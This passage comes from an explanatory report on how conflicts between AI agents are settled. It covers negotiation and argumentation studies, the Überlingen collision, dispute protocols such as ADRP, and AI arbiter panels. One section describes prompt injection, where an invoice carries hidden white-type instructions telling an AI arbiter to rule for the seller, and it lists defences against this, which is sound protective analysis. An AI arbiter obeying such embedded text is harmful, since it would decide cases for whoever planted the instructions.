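Suppose the cost agent halves its diesel request to 0.3 MW but keeps its battery request, and the reserve agent changes nothing. The cost agent's weight rises to 1.34, and the compromise shifts from 0.3 MW of diesel and no battery use to 0.17 MW of diesel and 0.05 MW of battery discharge. By giving way on diesel, the cost agent has brought battery use closer to what it requested. The actual trials ended with similar results, with little diesel and a modest battery discharge.

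The reward disappears if the agents disagree about only one quantity, such as a temperature. An agent that moves closer to the midpoint gains weight, but its request also pulls the compromise less far from the midpoint. The two effects cancel exactly, so the compromise doesn't move.

Each score below is an agent's average over 20 trials, where 1 is the best possible outcome for that agent. The last column describes one randomly chosen trial of each method.

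| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent | Rounds to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of first requests | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 | 9 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 | None within 10 |

All three methods beat the midpoint, although mediation barely helped the cost agent. In the trial that ended without agreement, the reserve agent conceded less and less because it would not let the batteries discharge. After ten rounds, the formula's last compromise became the ruling.

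Negotiation was the most efficient method, in that neither agent could usually have gained without the other losing. Its results also varied the most and were the least even within individual trials. More structure made the outcomes steadier and more even, but somewhat less efficient. This unevenness doesn't show up in the averages, where the gap between the two agents is no wider under negotiation than under the formula. Lopsided results can average out over many disputes, but that doesn't help a principal with only one, whatever definition of a fair division the parties adopt.

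Agreement may also have been easier here than between rival firms, because the cost agent was told it would "not be considered in the future" if ten rounds passed without a deal. A firm has little reason to threaten its own agent this way.

### Accepting arguments by their attacks

Some clashes involve opposing reasons, which can't be averaged. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents negotiate the requirements for new software, each representing a goal such as safety or efficiency. The system treats every proposal, criticism and revision as an argument and records which arguments attack which. It then calculates which arguments to accept, using a method that Phan Minh Dung published in the 1990s. The calculation uses only the attacks between arguments, not their content.

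The most cautious version is called grounded semantics. It first accepts every argument that has no attacker. It then accepts any argument whose attackers all come under attack from arguments already accepted, and repeats this step until nothing new qualifies. An example from the paper concerns a driverless car that combines data from several sensors:

- A (safety agent): combining the data may take up to 500 milliseconds, to allow for double-checking.
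- B (efficiency agent): the car plans its movements every 30 milliseconds, so 500 is too slow.
- C (safety agent): use a fast path that takes at most 30 milliseconds and a thorough path that takes at most 500.

B attacks A. C attacks B by answering its objection, and attacks A by replacing the original proposal. In the first step, C is accepted because it has no attacker. In the second, A and B both fail because C attacks them. C is therefore the only accepted argument, and the reasons are recorded.

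Small changes to the attacks can change the result. If C attacked only B, the second step would restore A, and the car would have to meet both requirements. If the efficiency agent added an argument D, that the fast path won't fit on the car's chip, D would defeat C and so restore B. The accepted arguments would then be B and D, both objections, so the designers would have no requirement.

The method also can't settle a plain contest for one resource. If two delivery agents claim the same loading bay at nine o'clock, each claim attacks the other, so grounded semantics accepts neither. Preferred semantics, a more permissive version, returns two acceptable sets with one claim in each. ArgRE can then choose between them using priority weights set for the project, which amounts to a precedence rule.

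Independent evaluators gave ArgRE's justifications an average rating of 4.32, compared with 3.07 for a method that merged the requirements without formal argumentation. These ratings suggest that ArgRE gives clearer reasons, but they don't show that it makes better decisions. A language model extracts the arguments from the discussion, and the calculation can't test whether the fast path would finish in 30 milliseconds.

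### The dispute over judgement at run time

Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, let a language model decide some conflicts directly. Ten agents run a simulated home. When two of them send different commands to the same device, the system works through four stages:

1. A command from the safety agent wins automatically.
2. Otherwise, a language model chooses after reading both commands, the sensor data and the residents' preferences.
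3. If the model fails, a formula scores each agent on its record and its priority.
4. As a last resort, the agent with the higher fixed priority wins.

The third-stage score is 0.6 × acceptance rate × (1 − 0.5 × conflict rate) + 0.4 × priority. For example, if the energy agent has a priority of 0.6, an acceptance rate of 90% and a conflict rate of 40%, it scores 0.67. A climate agent with a priority of 0.5, an acceptance rate of 95% and a conflict rate of 10% scores 0.74 and wins. The formula penalises an agent for being in conflicts, whoever caused them.

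The first stage is not entirely fixed, because the safety agent is a language model. If it raises a false alarm, no later stage can overrule it. The device software provides the fixed protection, responding to smoke or gas above a set level before any model is involved. In the final set of tests, the system accepted all 3,916 of the agents' decisions, but Rangila and her co-authors didn't measure whether the rulings were right.

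*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for building legal and contractual limits into the software around agents, would rule out the second stage. Besanson argues that a conflict must either follow a precedence rule declared before deployment or go to a person. He would not let a language model settle it silently at run time, or let agents negotiate it in ordinary language, because nobody could audit the result. His standard for an audit is that a program should be able to check every logged action against the specification without access to the model.

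SARC has several rules for combining the limits on different agents. An action may proceed only if no agent's hard limit forbids it. When a matter needs escalation for several reasons, regulation ranks above contracts, and contracts above operational rules. If several principals have a say, all of them must consent unless the specification states otherwise. If nobody answers an escalation in time, the system refuses the action. In Besanson's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more is denied if no manager responds within ten minutes.

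This approach needs enough reviewers. In a synthetic test with 1,000 purchase orders, SARC escalated about 160. Besanson assumed two reviewers who take six minutes per case on average. If they are busy 42% of the time, as in the test, his queueing formula gives a mean wait of 1.3 minutes. If they are busy 80% of the time, the mean wait is 10.7 minutes, longer than the ten-minute limit in the example.

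The main reply to Besanson is that no specification covers every clash. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair can conflict in many ways. Poudel and his co-authors favour language-model agents partly because they remove the need to write conflict rules for every possible interaction. Rangila and colleagues argue that a simultaneous smoke alarm and power surge require judgement that no fixed condition can encode. Their example is weak, since their own system handles smoke with a fixed rule. A better example is a home where health ranks above climate control. That ranking could keep a bedroom window shut against a faint haze on a dangerously hot night.

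AURA partly addresses this reply. Its limits describe acceptable states of the network, so they apply to any pair of agents and nobody has to list the possible clashes. This works when the resource is measurable and the limits are known, but it doesn't determine who most deserves the last two units.

The power-grid study supports Besanson's concern about audits, because outcomes varied across 20 trials even though the agents faced the same hour with the same instructions each time. The smart-home system logs the reasons for each ruling, but a logged reason doesn't guarantee that the same facts would produce the same ruling tomorrow. The disagreement is therefore largely about what an audit has to show. A record of reasons is probably enough for a thermostat setting that a resident can reverse. Where a mistake would have serious consequences, a sensible compromise would be to let the model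 choose only among options that pass fixed checks like AURA's, though none of these studies tested that combination.

Besanson acknowledges that SARC doesn't yet cover markets in which some agents belong to outsiders. In such a market no single organisation can declare the precedence rules for everyone, so the parties would have to agree on them first.

### When there is no time to ask

Escalating a conflict, or refusing every action until someone answers, works only if waiting is safe, and in the air it may not be. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. When two equipped aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS isn't an AI agent, but it is a clear case of machines settling a conflict between themselves while a person gives orders to one side.

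On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. The official investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), found that air traffic control in Zurich noticed the danger too late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the Boeing received its instruction, killing all 71 people on board. The Boeing's crew had reported their descent to Zurich only 13 seconds before the collision.

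The Tupolev's crew chose the wrong instruction, but they were not solely to blame. BFU found that the rules on TCAS from international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the ambiguous international rules differently. The air navigation company had also tolerated, for years, having only one controller working during quiet periods at night.

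The collision supports Besanson's demand that precedence be declared in advance, but it also shows where escalation and refusal fail. No reviewer could have heard both crews in 36 seconds, and refusing both manoeuvres would have left the aircraft on course to collide. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees.

A clear rule works only if people follow it. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* concerns a near-collision between an Airbus A319 and a business jet in June 2011. According to a news summary reposted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013), the board found that one crew followed TCAS at first but then obeyed the controller. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

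Human overrides of AI agents should go through the arbiter. If the arbiter has given two agents coordinated instructions, a person who countermands only one of them can cause the collision the instructions were meant to prevent. The arbiter can change both instructions together, and the person should be able to see what each agent has been told. If there isn't time to go through the arbiter, the declared rule has to stand until the danger has passed, and any complaint can be reviewed afterwards.

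## Opening a case: consent, standing and evidence

A fixed rule can settle a conflict over radio capacity or airspace without anyone making a claim, but a dispute over finished work usually reaches an arbiter only when one side opens a case. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on earlier choices: whether both sides agreed to arbitration, who has the right to file, and what records they kept.

### What the parties should agree first

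Before any money moves, the two sides need to agree on five things:

- forum: who will decide a dispute, and under which law
- rules: the deadlines, the fees and what counts as evidence
- acceptance criteria: the tests that a delivery must pass
- remedies: what the arbiter can order, such as a refund or a second attempt, and how to work out the amount
- escrow: who holds the payment and what releases it

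Either side can still refuse a deal before agreeing to it, but after a failed delivery, whoever has the money has little reason to accept any arbitration forum. Published rules, such as DecisionLayer's Agentic Arbitration Rules of October 2026, can save the parties from negotiating every arbitration term for a small purchase. An agent still has to find the terms that apply and keep proof of them.

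### Finding and proving the terms

The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a legal technology company, launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) for this purpose on 24 June 2026. It uses a cryptographic fingerprint, also called a hash, which is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file, even one comma, produces a different code. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, a purchase works like this:

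1. The buyer's agent downloads the seller's terms.
2. It calculates their fingerprint and compares it with the one the seller quoted.
3. If the two match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays, and the payment record includes the fingerprint.
4. Each side keeps its own copy of the terms.

If the parties later disagree about the terms, either can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the payment record. Under the Legal Context Protocol, the version in the receipt governs, so a seller that doubles its cancellation charge in March can't apply the new charge to a February purchase. But the check requires a copy of the terms, and if the buyer's agent deletes its copy, it can't reconstruct the terms from the fingerprint.

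The specification requires far less than these four steps. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a pre-launch preview, requires a seller only to publish a small file at a fixed web address with a link to its terms. The fingerprint and the choice of arbiter are optional, so a seller can comply without naming any forum for disputes.

The Legal Context Protocol preview has four levels. At the lowest, an agent gives implied consent to the linked terms by going ahead with a purchase. The second level adds the fingerprint, the third adds a signature, and the fourth adds links to services such as arbitration and escrow. Implied consent is a weak basis for arbitration when the principal has never seen the terms and might have refused them.

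The American Arbitration Association's announcement of LCP acknowledges that the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. The association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* also excludes model mistakes and problems with an agent's authority from the protocol's scope. A fingerprint can show that an agent accepted arbitration in New York, but not that its principal had allowed it to.

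Payment networks deal with part of that problem. Under Visa's rules, as described in Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), platforms that let agents place orders must verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated and keep records. A platform that does all this is probably safe from Visa's fines, but a customer can still claim that it exceeded its authority.

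### Two drafts without official standing

LCP covers only the terms, but two Internet-Drafts cover the case itself. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (ADP) (Kotecha, 2025) sets out how a service should receive a claim, notify the other side, collect evidence and deliver a ruling. The parties can choose arbitration, mediation, a technical expert's decision or a mixture. The other draft, ADRP, by Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI, also covers consent, fees and the release of escrow.

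Neither ADP nor ADRP is a standard. ADP has expired and seems to have no later version. The IETF's tracker lists ADRP as an active individual draft that expires on 8 March 2027. It is not in any of the streams through which a draft can become an RFC, the series in which the IETF publishes its standards. Stone's April version was intended for the standards track, but the September revision is meant only to be informational.

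Both authors also have a commercial interest. Kotecha names his company, Consulate, as the first to run ADP in production, and SwarmSync would select ADRP's arbiters. ADP encourages services to publish bias scores for their arbiters, but a poor test would make those scores unreliable.

The IETF's ADRP draft establishes consent through an "Arbitration Mandate", which the principal signs before putting an agent to work. The mandate names the pool of arbiters, the governing law, the fees and the value limits. The principal can replace it at any time, but the old version still applies to transactions already under way. AI panels handle disputes over transactions of up to $1,000, and human arbiters handle larger ones. A third class of transaction settles instantly and has no dispute procedure. For now, the scheme covers only business transactions within the United States.

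The mandate is clearer evidence of consent than a purchase, because the principal signs it, not the agent. However, the buyer and seller each have their own mandate, signed by their own principal, and ADRP has no rule for mandates that name different governing laws. Software should therefore compare the two before the agents trade.

### Who may file

In ADP, the complaining party's agent files the claim and the other party's agent answers it. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the service may rule by default. A principal could therefore lose because its agent was offline, before any person had heard of the claim.

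Under ADRP, only principals can file a claim, but agents can raise a flag, a signed message of at most one kilobyte, to warn the principal that something looks wrong. A flag lapses if the principal doesn't act on it within 72 hours for smaller transactions or 14 days for larger ones. The case begins when the principal files a claim and pays the fee, with or without a flag. Stone bases the rule that only principals can file on American law, which treats software as carrying out a transaction and the principal as the party to it.

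This prevents two agents from running up fees against each other overnight, but it also makes small claims expensive. The filing fee on a $20 purchase is $2, and ten minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour costs the firm another $10. Many principals will sensibly decide not to pursue such losses, and a seller that knows this has less reason to be careful with small orders.

A principal may appoint a delegate to file on its behalf. Stone's examples are an outside lawyer and a compliance team, but he doesn't require the delegate to be human. If a principal could appoint a second agent, the distinction between flagging and filing would largely disappear.

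Flags also depend on an agent reporting problems it may have caused. A firm that relies on them should have separate software compare each delivery with the original request.

### What a signed record proves

Both drafts store evidence as a chain. Suppose the log of a hotel booking has three entries: the agent searched, chose a room and paid. The second entry includes the fingerprint of the first, and the third includes the fingerprint of the second. If someone later edits the search entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the second entry. Each entry also carries a signature that identifies who made it.

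Kotecha requires a fingerprint, a signature and a timestamp for every piece of evidence. The timestamp can come from a timestamping service or a blockchain. Without an outside timestamp, someone with all the signing keys could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. To check a chain under ADP, a program verifies every signature, recalculates every fingerprint, compares each link with the entry before it and confirms that the times are in order.

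A chain can pass all these checks and still omit actions that nobody logged or contain false entries, such as an agent's record of a delivery that never happened. Records from someone with no stake in the outcome, such as a carrier or a payment company, are the best check on both problems.

An accurate log can prove what an agent did without settling whether that matched the request. If an agent was asked to book a room in "Portland" and reserved one in Portland, Maine, the arbitrator also needs evidence of what the principal wanted and what the other side could have known. Earlier messages or a calendar entry for a meeting in Oregon would help more than another signature on the log.

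### Questions for code and questions of meaning

ADRP divides disputes on this basis. Code is meant to settle claims that someone altered the log, that its timestamps are out of order or that a third party's data contradict it. It also handles claims that an agent exceeded its instructions or used an expired authorisation. Arbiters decide whether the work was good enough, what an unclear order meant, and whether work that met every written test was still useless to the buyer. A party might disguise a complaint about quality as a claim of tampering, so the software has to check each claim's label against the evidence.

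Code can settle only some claims that an agent went beyond its instructions. It can tell whether the agent exceeded a $300 spending limit, but not always whether a hotel is "near the station". The April IETF version assigned these claims to code in one table and to arbiters in another. The September revision dropped the second table and left them with code.

ADRP also doesn't specify how code would reach a decision. The only procedure it sets out in full starts from a ruling signed by an authorised arbiter. The program checks the signatures and the chain, then passes on the arbiter's verdict. But ADRP forbids sending this class of dispute to an arbiter, so there would be no signed ruling to check. A company building the system would have to write the decision procedure itself.

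Acceptance criteria can let code decide a question instead of arbiters. An order under ADRP can require certain words in the result, a particular data format or a pass from an agreed test program. It can also mark an item for arbitration. The seller gets paid without a ruling if every check passes or if the buyer raises no objection within the agreed period (72 hours in Stone's example). If the order contains no checks, a dispute goes to the arbiters.

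A criterion requiring "Oregon" in the hotel's address would have caught the mistake, but it would also pass an Oregon hotel booked for the wrong week. Narrow criteria can therefore be worse for a buyer than none, because if the booking passes, the buyer may no longer be able to complain that the room is useless.

Few buyers will write such checks by hand, so Stone requires a tool that turns plain English into them, though he doesn't specify how it should work. If the tool also takes "Portland" to mean Maine, the agent's mistake will pass the check. The principal should see the finished checks in plain words before the agent starts.

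Nobody yet knows how many disputes this would leave for arbiters. Stone's figures for other platforms are not a reliable guide, because he cites only general material about Kleros, Upwork and Stripe, and nothing for eBay. He also includes two estimates, 35–45% and 25%, of the chance that a typical order will have good enough criteria. These are opinions, not measurements, from Archaeologist and EpistemicAuditor, two participants in a brainstorming session between what were apparently AI agents. Stone proposes a 90-day trial to find out.

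### A $250 room in the wrong Portland

The hotel comes from ADRP's worked example, in which a small business sends an agent to book a room for $250. The business wants Portland, Oregon, but the order doesn't name a state and its list of acceptance criteria is empty. The agent books a room in Portland, Maine, then flags the problem.

The business agrees that the booking is wrong, files a claim and pays a fee of $25, which is 10% of the price. Software picks a panel of AI arbiters at random from the pool. The business submits its original order and the agent's log, and the operator of the hotel's agent points out that the order contained no criteria. The panel finds that the agent's choice was reasonable, although the business meant Oregon. It awards 70% of the price ($175) to the business and 30% ($75) to the seller, both paid from escrow. The business also gets half its fee back, which leaves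 it $87.50 out of pocket.

No stated rule produces the 70/30 split. The panel says the buyer should bear 30% because its order was ambiguous, but that reason would support 20% or 50% just as well.

More familiar principles lead to different results. Courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which here would let the hotel keep the full $250. Applying the hotel's cancellation policy might cost the buyer the price of one night or nothing. If the arbiter compensated only actual losses, a hotel that resold the room could keep little or none of the money.

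The hotel may not belong in the case. The buyer's own agent chose the city, and the hotel supplied the room the agent booked. Unless the hotel's side had reason to notice the confusion, it seems the complaint should be against whoever built or ran the buyer's agent. ADRP has no separate route for such a claim, and its example goes straight to dividing the money between buyer and seller.

The fee raises the same difficulty. A claimant that wins gets the whole fee back, one that loses with new evidence gets half, and one that files a frivolous claim gets nothing. These rules don't cover a partial win, and the example treats a buyer that recovered 70% of its money as having lost. Arbiters are also entitled to 2% of the price, $5 in this case, from the losing party's share of the escrow. The example omits this payment, and it is unclear who would owe it after a split ruling.

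Anyone can run ADRP's verification program on this ruling and get the same result, $175 to the buyer. This confirms that an authorised arbiter signed the ruling, but not that 70% was the right figure. Later rulings could also repeat 70%, even if it was arbitrary, because arbiters must either cite this ruling in similar cases or explain why theirs differs. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on a remedy in advance. For example, they could agree that the seller's cancellation terms apply whenever an order has two reasonable readings.

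### When the arbiter is late

An AI panel has four hours to rule on a claim of this size, and a human panel has 24 hours for a larger one. ADRP contradicts itself about what happens when a panel misses its deadline. Under its table of settings, the buyer gets a refund. Its text instead recommends keeping the money in escrow and giving the case to another panel, and a missed deadline must not silently become a ruling. In the IETF version from April, the table and the text both required a refund. Stone appears to have revised the text in September and overlooked the table.

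Two companies could therefore follow different parts of the same document, and one would refund a buyer while the other kept the money locked up. The case for holding the money, as the text requires, is stronger, because an automatic refund rewards any buyer that can slow the arbiters down, for instance by overloading their service until the four hours have passed. But holding the money makes an honest seller wait longer to be paid, and ADRP sets no limit on how many times a case can be reassigned. Allowing one reassignment, then passing the case to a named person with a fixed deadline, would limit both the buyer's incentive to stall and the seller's wait.

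### Forged evidence and text that steers the arbiter

AI tools have made it easy to fake a convincing invoice or photograph. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA Blockchain Efforts Redefine Document Integrity in ADR Cases* describes one defence, a service that registers and authenticates documents on a blockchain. In Artificial Lawyer's *AAA Partners With Legal Blockchain Pioneer Integra* (2025), the association gives AI-driven manipulation and forgery as its reason for the service. Registration can show that a document hasn't changed since a certain date, but not that it was genuine on that date. A contract registered at signing is therefore much stronger evidence than a photograph registered after the dispute began.

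Evidence can also contain instructions to the arbiter. An invoice might instruct any AI model that reads it to decide for the seller, perhaps in white type that a person wouldn't notice. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read. A valid signature identifies the party that submitted the file but doesn't prevent the injection. ADRP lists colluding arbiters and backdated signatures among its security risks but omits prompt injection, even though AI panels would decide its smaller cases.

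Several precautions reduce the risk:

- Convert each file to the text a person would see, and keep the original so that someone can inspect what the conversion removed.
- Have a separate model, with no say in the ruling, extract dates, amounts and quotations into a fixed form for the arbiter.
- Let each side read and challenge everything the other submits.
- Decide the case again without any suspicious passage, and send it to a person if the ruling changes.
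- Give the arbiter no power beyond choosing one of the agreed remedies.

None of these is enough alone. A filter that deletes every instruction would also delete legitimate evidence, because the evidence in a dispute over what an agent was told to do will include its instructions. The limit on the arbiter's powers is the most dependable of the five because it holds even when the arbiter has been fooled, so a manipulated ruling could still cost someone $250 but couldn't empty an account.

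### Carrying out the ruling

Under ADRP, the payment stays in escrow until the case ends. Once an arbiter has signed a ruling, software checks it and instructs the payment service to release, refund or divide the money. SwarmSync would rely on companies such as Stripe to hold the funds. ADP is looser, since a ruling can either trigger a payment by software or give the loser a deadline to comply (30 days in Kotecha's example), in which case enforcement depends on the loser's cooperation.

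Escrow can only pay out the money it holds. If the business missed a $20,000 contract because its employee had no room in Oregon, the $250 wouldn't cover much of the loss. Escrow also ties up money on every transaction, including the great majority that go well. ADRP sets the holding period at seven days for smaller transactions and 21 for larger ones.

For cheap, frequent purchases, Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* suggests checking before or around the time of payment that the seller has delivered what it promised, since arbitration afterwards would cost more than it recovered. It recommends escrow for high-value commitments. Where two firms trade regularly, it suggests reputation records and lists of approved or blocked partners.

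Many conflicts involve no payment. When two agents conflict over an office thermostat, the useful remedy is to change what each may do, for example by limiting one to a range of 19 to 22 degrees or requiring a person's approval to go outside it. The same approach can prevent another wrong booking if the principal requires confirmation whenever a place name has more than one match. The Sociable reports that Internet Court uses MetaMask's software for delegating powers to agents. In principle, a ruling there could therefore narrow an agent's permissions as well as move money.

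A permission change can do more damage than a refund. For example, losing access to a marketplace for a week may cost a seller's agent far more than the sum in dispute. A ruling that removes a permission should therefore specify which one, for how long, and what would restore it.

Withdrawing an agent's permissions can also interfere with the case. Agents in ADRP act under a digital credential called a Standing Token, and a principal that discovers a misbehaving agent would naturally revoke its token at once. But a revoked token can't support a new claim, so the rule, read literally, would stop the principal from filing over what the agent had just done. A safer design would suspend the agent's power to act but preserve the principal's right to file.

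## Deciding a contested case with AI arbiters

Once both sides have filed their evidence, an operator can give the case to a single AI model, or ask several models to vote without seeing one another's answers and let the majority decide. It can also have the models read one another's reasoning before a final vote, which researchers call deliberation. Deliberation costs the most because every arbiter has to read all the others' arguments. It is worth the extra money only if it leads to better rulings or reliably flags bad ones.

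### One model against a contested vote

The test closest to real arbitration uses Polymarket's disputed questions, which UMA's token holders decide by vote. Wen and colleagues found that models could barely predict disputes but did better at deciding them. They gave five models with web access 259 disputed markets that UMA had already resolved, and asked them to apply Polymarket's rules using only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its most common answer counted as its ruling.

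| Model | Rulings that matched UMA's | Cases with the same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top three are too close to rank, since only four cases separate first from third. Stability was a poor guide to agreement with UMA. The search version of GPT-4o usually repeated its answer but matched UMA least often. Stability still matters to the parties, because with an unstable arbiter a seller could win a case one day and lose the same case the next. Ordinary GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in more than a third of cases.

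A model can also match UMA's decision and still be wrong. The question about the Ukrainian president's suit drew more than $200 million in trading, and the token holders voted "No". Bettors complained that a few people controlled the vote and had interpreted "suit" subjectively, while UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied any manipulation. A model that answered "Yes" would have lost a point in this experiment even if that answer was correct.

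Suppose, for illustration, that UMA's voters are right in 95% of disputes. A model that matches them in 89.6% of yes-or-no cases could then be right in as few as 84.6% of them, if it repeats all the voters' mistakes, or as many as 94.6%, if it avoids them all.

Even as a measure of agreement, the score is hard to interpret. Wen and his co-authors don't report how many of the 259 markets ended in "Yes". If 80% had ended in "No", a program that always answered "No" would have beaten two of the five models. The models were also only told to ignore later pages, so some may have seen the result of the vote.

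Accuracy also depends on the subject. Kota describes a test by Chainlink Labs, part of a company that supplies data to blockchains, in which a system built on GPT-4o answered 1,660 settled Polymarket questions. It was right on 99.7% of the sports questions but only 84.3% of the political ones. All of these markets had attracted more than $100,000 in bets, so they probably had better press coverage than most, whereas a dispute over the colour of a sofa has no press coverage or official result.

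### GenLayer's first round

GenLayer, the AI jury behind Internet Court, replaces the single model with a small panel. The panel's members are validators, which are computers whose operators have deposited tokens that they can lose for bad conduct. A case goes through these steps:

1. The network draws five validators at random and makes one of them the leader, according to GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* (2025). An operator with a larger deposit has a better chance of selection.
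2. The leader's model reads the case and proposes a result.
3. Each of the other validators checks the proposal, normally by running the same task on its own model and comparing the two results.
4. The validators submit encrypted votes to accept or reject the proposal, so none can copy another's vote.
5. After everyone has voted, the validators reveal their votes.
6. If a majority accepts, the leader's result becomes the provisional ruling, which anyone can appeal to a larger panel.

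If there is no majority, another leader makes a new proposal. According to GenLayer's *Transaction execution*, a case ends as "undetermined" if every leader fails. That outcome leaves the contract unchanged, so money in escrow would presumably stay there until another rule released it.

The other models vote on the leader's proposal, which gives the leader some discretion. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* lets the developer of a contract decide how close two results must be. For example, the winner might have to match exactly, while a refund could differ by up to ten percentage points. If the other four models would each refund 50% of the price of a sofa, a leader could propose anything from 40% to 60% and still win their votes. The contract records the leader's figure and discards the others. Taking the middle of the five figures would remove this advantage.

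The developer also writes the check that validators run on the leader's answer. GenLayer warns against checks that test only the answer's format, since these let the leader decide for the whole panel. For decisions that settle money, it recommends that validators work out the answer themselves. A developer can also turn off the comparison to save fees. Before accepting this kind of forum, a principal should find out which check, if any, the contract uses.

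GenLayer describes its validators as running diverse models, but that diversity seems to depend on the operators. GenLayer's *Validators and Validator Roles* says each operator sets up a model "depending on the network's requirements" and states no rule that a panel's models must differ. Encapsulate's *Genlayer Bradbury Testnet* likewise says validators "may" use different models. If operators with 40% of the deposits chose the same model, and the network drew each seat separately, that model would have at least three of the five seats in about 32% of cases.

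The penalties could push operators further in this direction. A validator that dissents risks losing part of its deposit, and the safest way to agree with the other validators is to run the model that most of them use. An operator who ran a better model would lose money if it was often right when the others were wrong.

### What the jury theorem requires

GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose three arbiters each decide correctly with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so one arbiter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely.

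The majority is right in two situations. All three arbiters may be right, which has probability *p*³. Or two may be right and the third wrong, which has probability *p*²(1 − *p*) for each of the three possible pairs. The chance of a correct ruling is therefore

P = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three independent arbiters are each right 82% of the time, their majority is right about 91.4% of the time (0.551 + 0.363). The panel makes fewer than half as many errors as one arbiter, and five arbiters would reach 95.6%. But if each arbiter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, so a panel does worse than a single arbiter on the kind of case its members usually misread.

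Independence is the hardest condition to meet. In *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus*, a defence of GenLayer's design, jmlago (2025) argues that even validators running the same model are independent if each uses a different random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices as it composes an answer. The argument holds for any single case, because two runs with different seeds are like two rolls of the same die.

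A model's accuracy varies from case to case. A model might be right 98% of the time on four-fifths of cases and 18% of the time on the rest, for an average of 82%. A majority of five votes from this model would almost always be right on the easy cases, but only 4.4% of the time on the hard ones. Overall accuracy would fall to 80.9%, compared with the 95.6% that Condorcet's jury theorem gives for five independent arbiters that are each right 82% of the time.

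jmlago treats this as a separate problem of "systematic bias". The post also concedes that the vote converges on the validators' majority view, which need not be the truth. That is a much weaker claim than GenLayer's own, which is that a group of independent reasoners is more likely to be correct than any individual. For the party that loses a case the model misreads, it makes no difference whether the problem is called dependence or bias.

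### Three models and 1,189 questions

Kota tested how much voting by a panel of models helps, using yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The panel was GPT-5 nano (listed as GPT-4o in the results tables), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model received the same set of up to ten web sources and gave an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. Always answering "No" would have been right 59% of the time.

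| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Llama 3.3 alone | 81.24% |
| Simple majority | 82.93% |
| Majority weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after deliberation | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by one percentage point, or 12 questions. Kota calls the improvement significant, but the reported significance tests compare the panels only with each other. On election questions, the best single model was right 95.0% of the time and the weighted panel 91.3%, partly because two models outvoted a third that was right.

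The panel fell so far short of 91.4% because the models were often wrong on the same questions. All three were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about seven if their errors had been independent. Error correlation, the usual measure of this overlap, is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the arbiters are always wrong together. It ranged from 0.529 to 0.689 across the three pairs. Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong.

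A short calculation converts the correlation into an effective number of votes. If each vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. When every pair of votes has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger, at *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The number of independent votes that would be equally precise is therefore

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

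Three arbiters with a correlation (*r*) of 0.6 count as about 1.4 independent votes (3 ÷ 2.2). Adding more arbiters of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.7.

The panel's accuracy depends on how the errors cluster as well as on this number. Suppose three arbiters share a single answer in 60% of cases and vote independently in the rest. Their correlation is then 0.6, and their majority is right 85.8% of the time. Kota's majority did worse because when two models outvoted the third, they were right in only 57.8% of cases, compared with 82% if their errors had been independent.

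Some of the shared errors came from gaps in the evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in a particular season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, so all three models answered "No". In another case, the sources contained only old forecasts of a share index, and the models treated the lack of a later figure as proof that the index had never reached the specified level.

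Better evidence would not have fixed every mistake. All three models were asked whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. They found estimates that added up to about $825 billion but answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" even when evidence was missing. Kota suggests letting them abstain, an option similar to "undetermined" in the early Internet Court tool.

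### Nine judges with two effective votes

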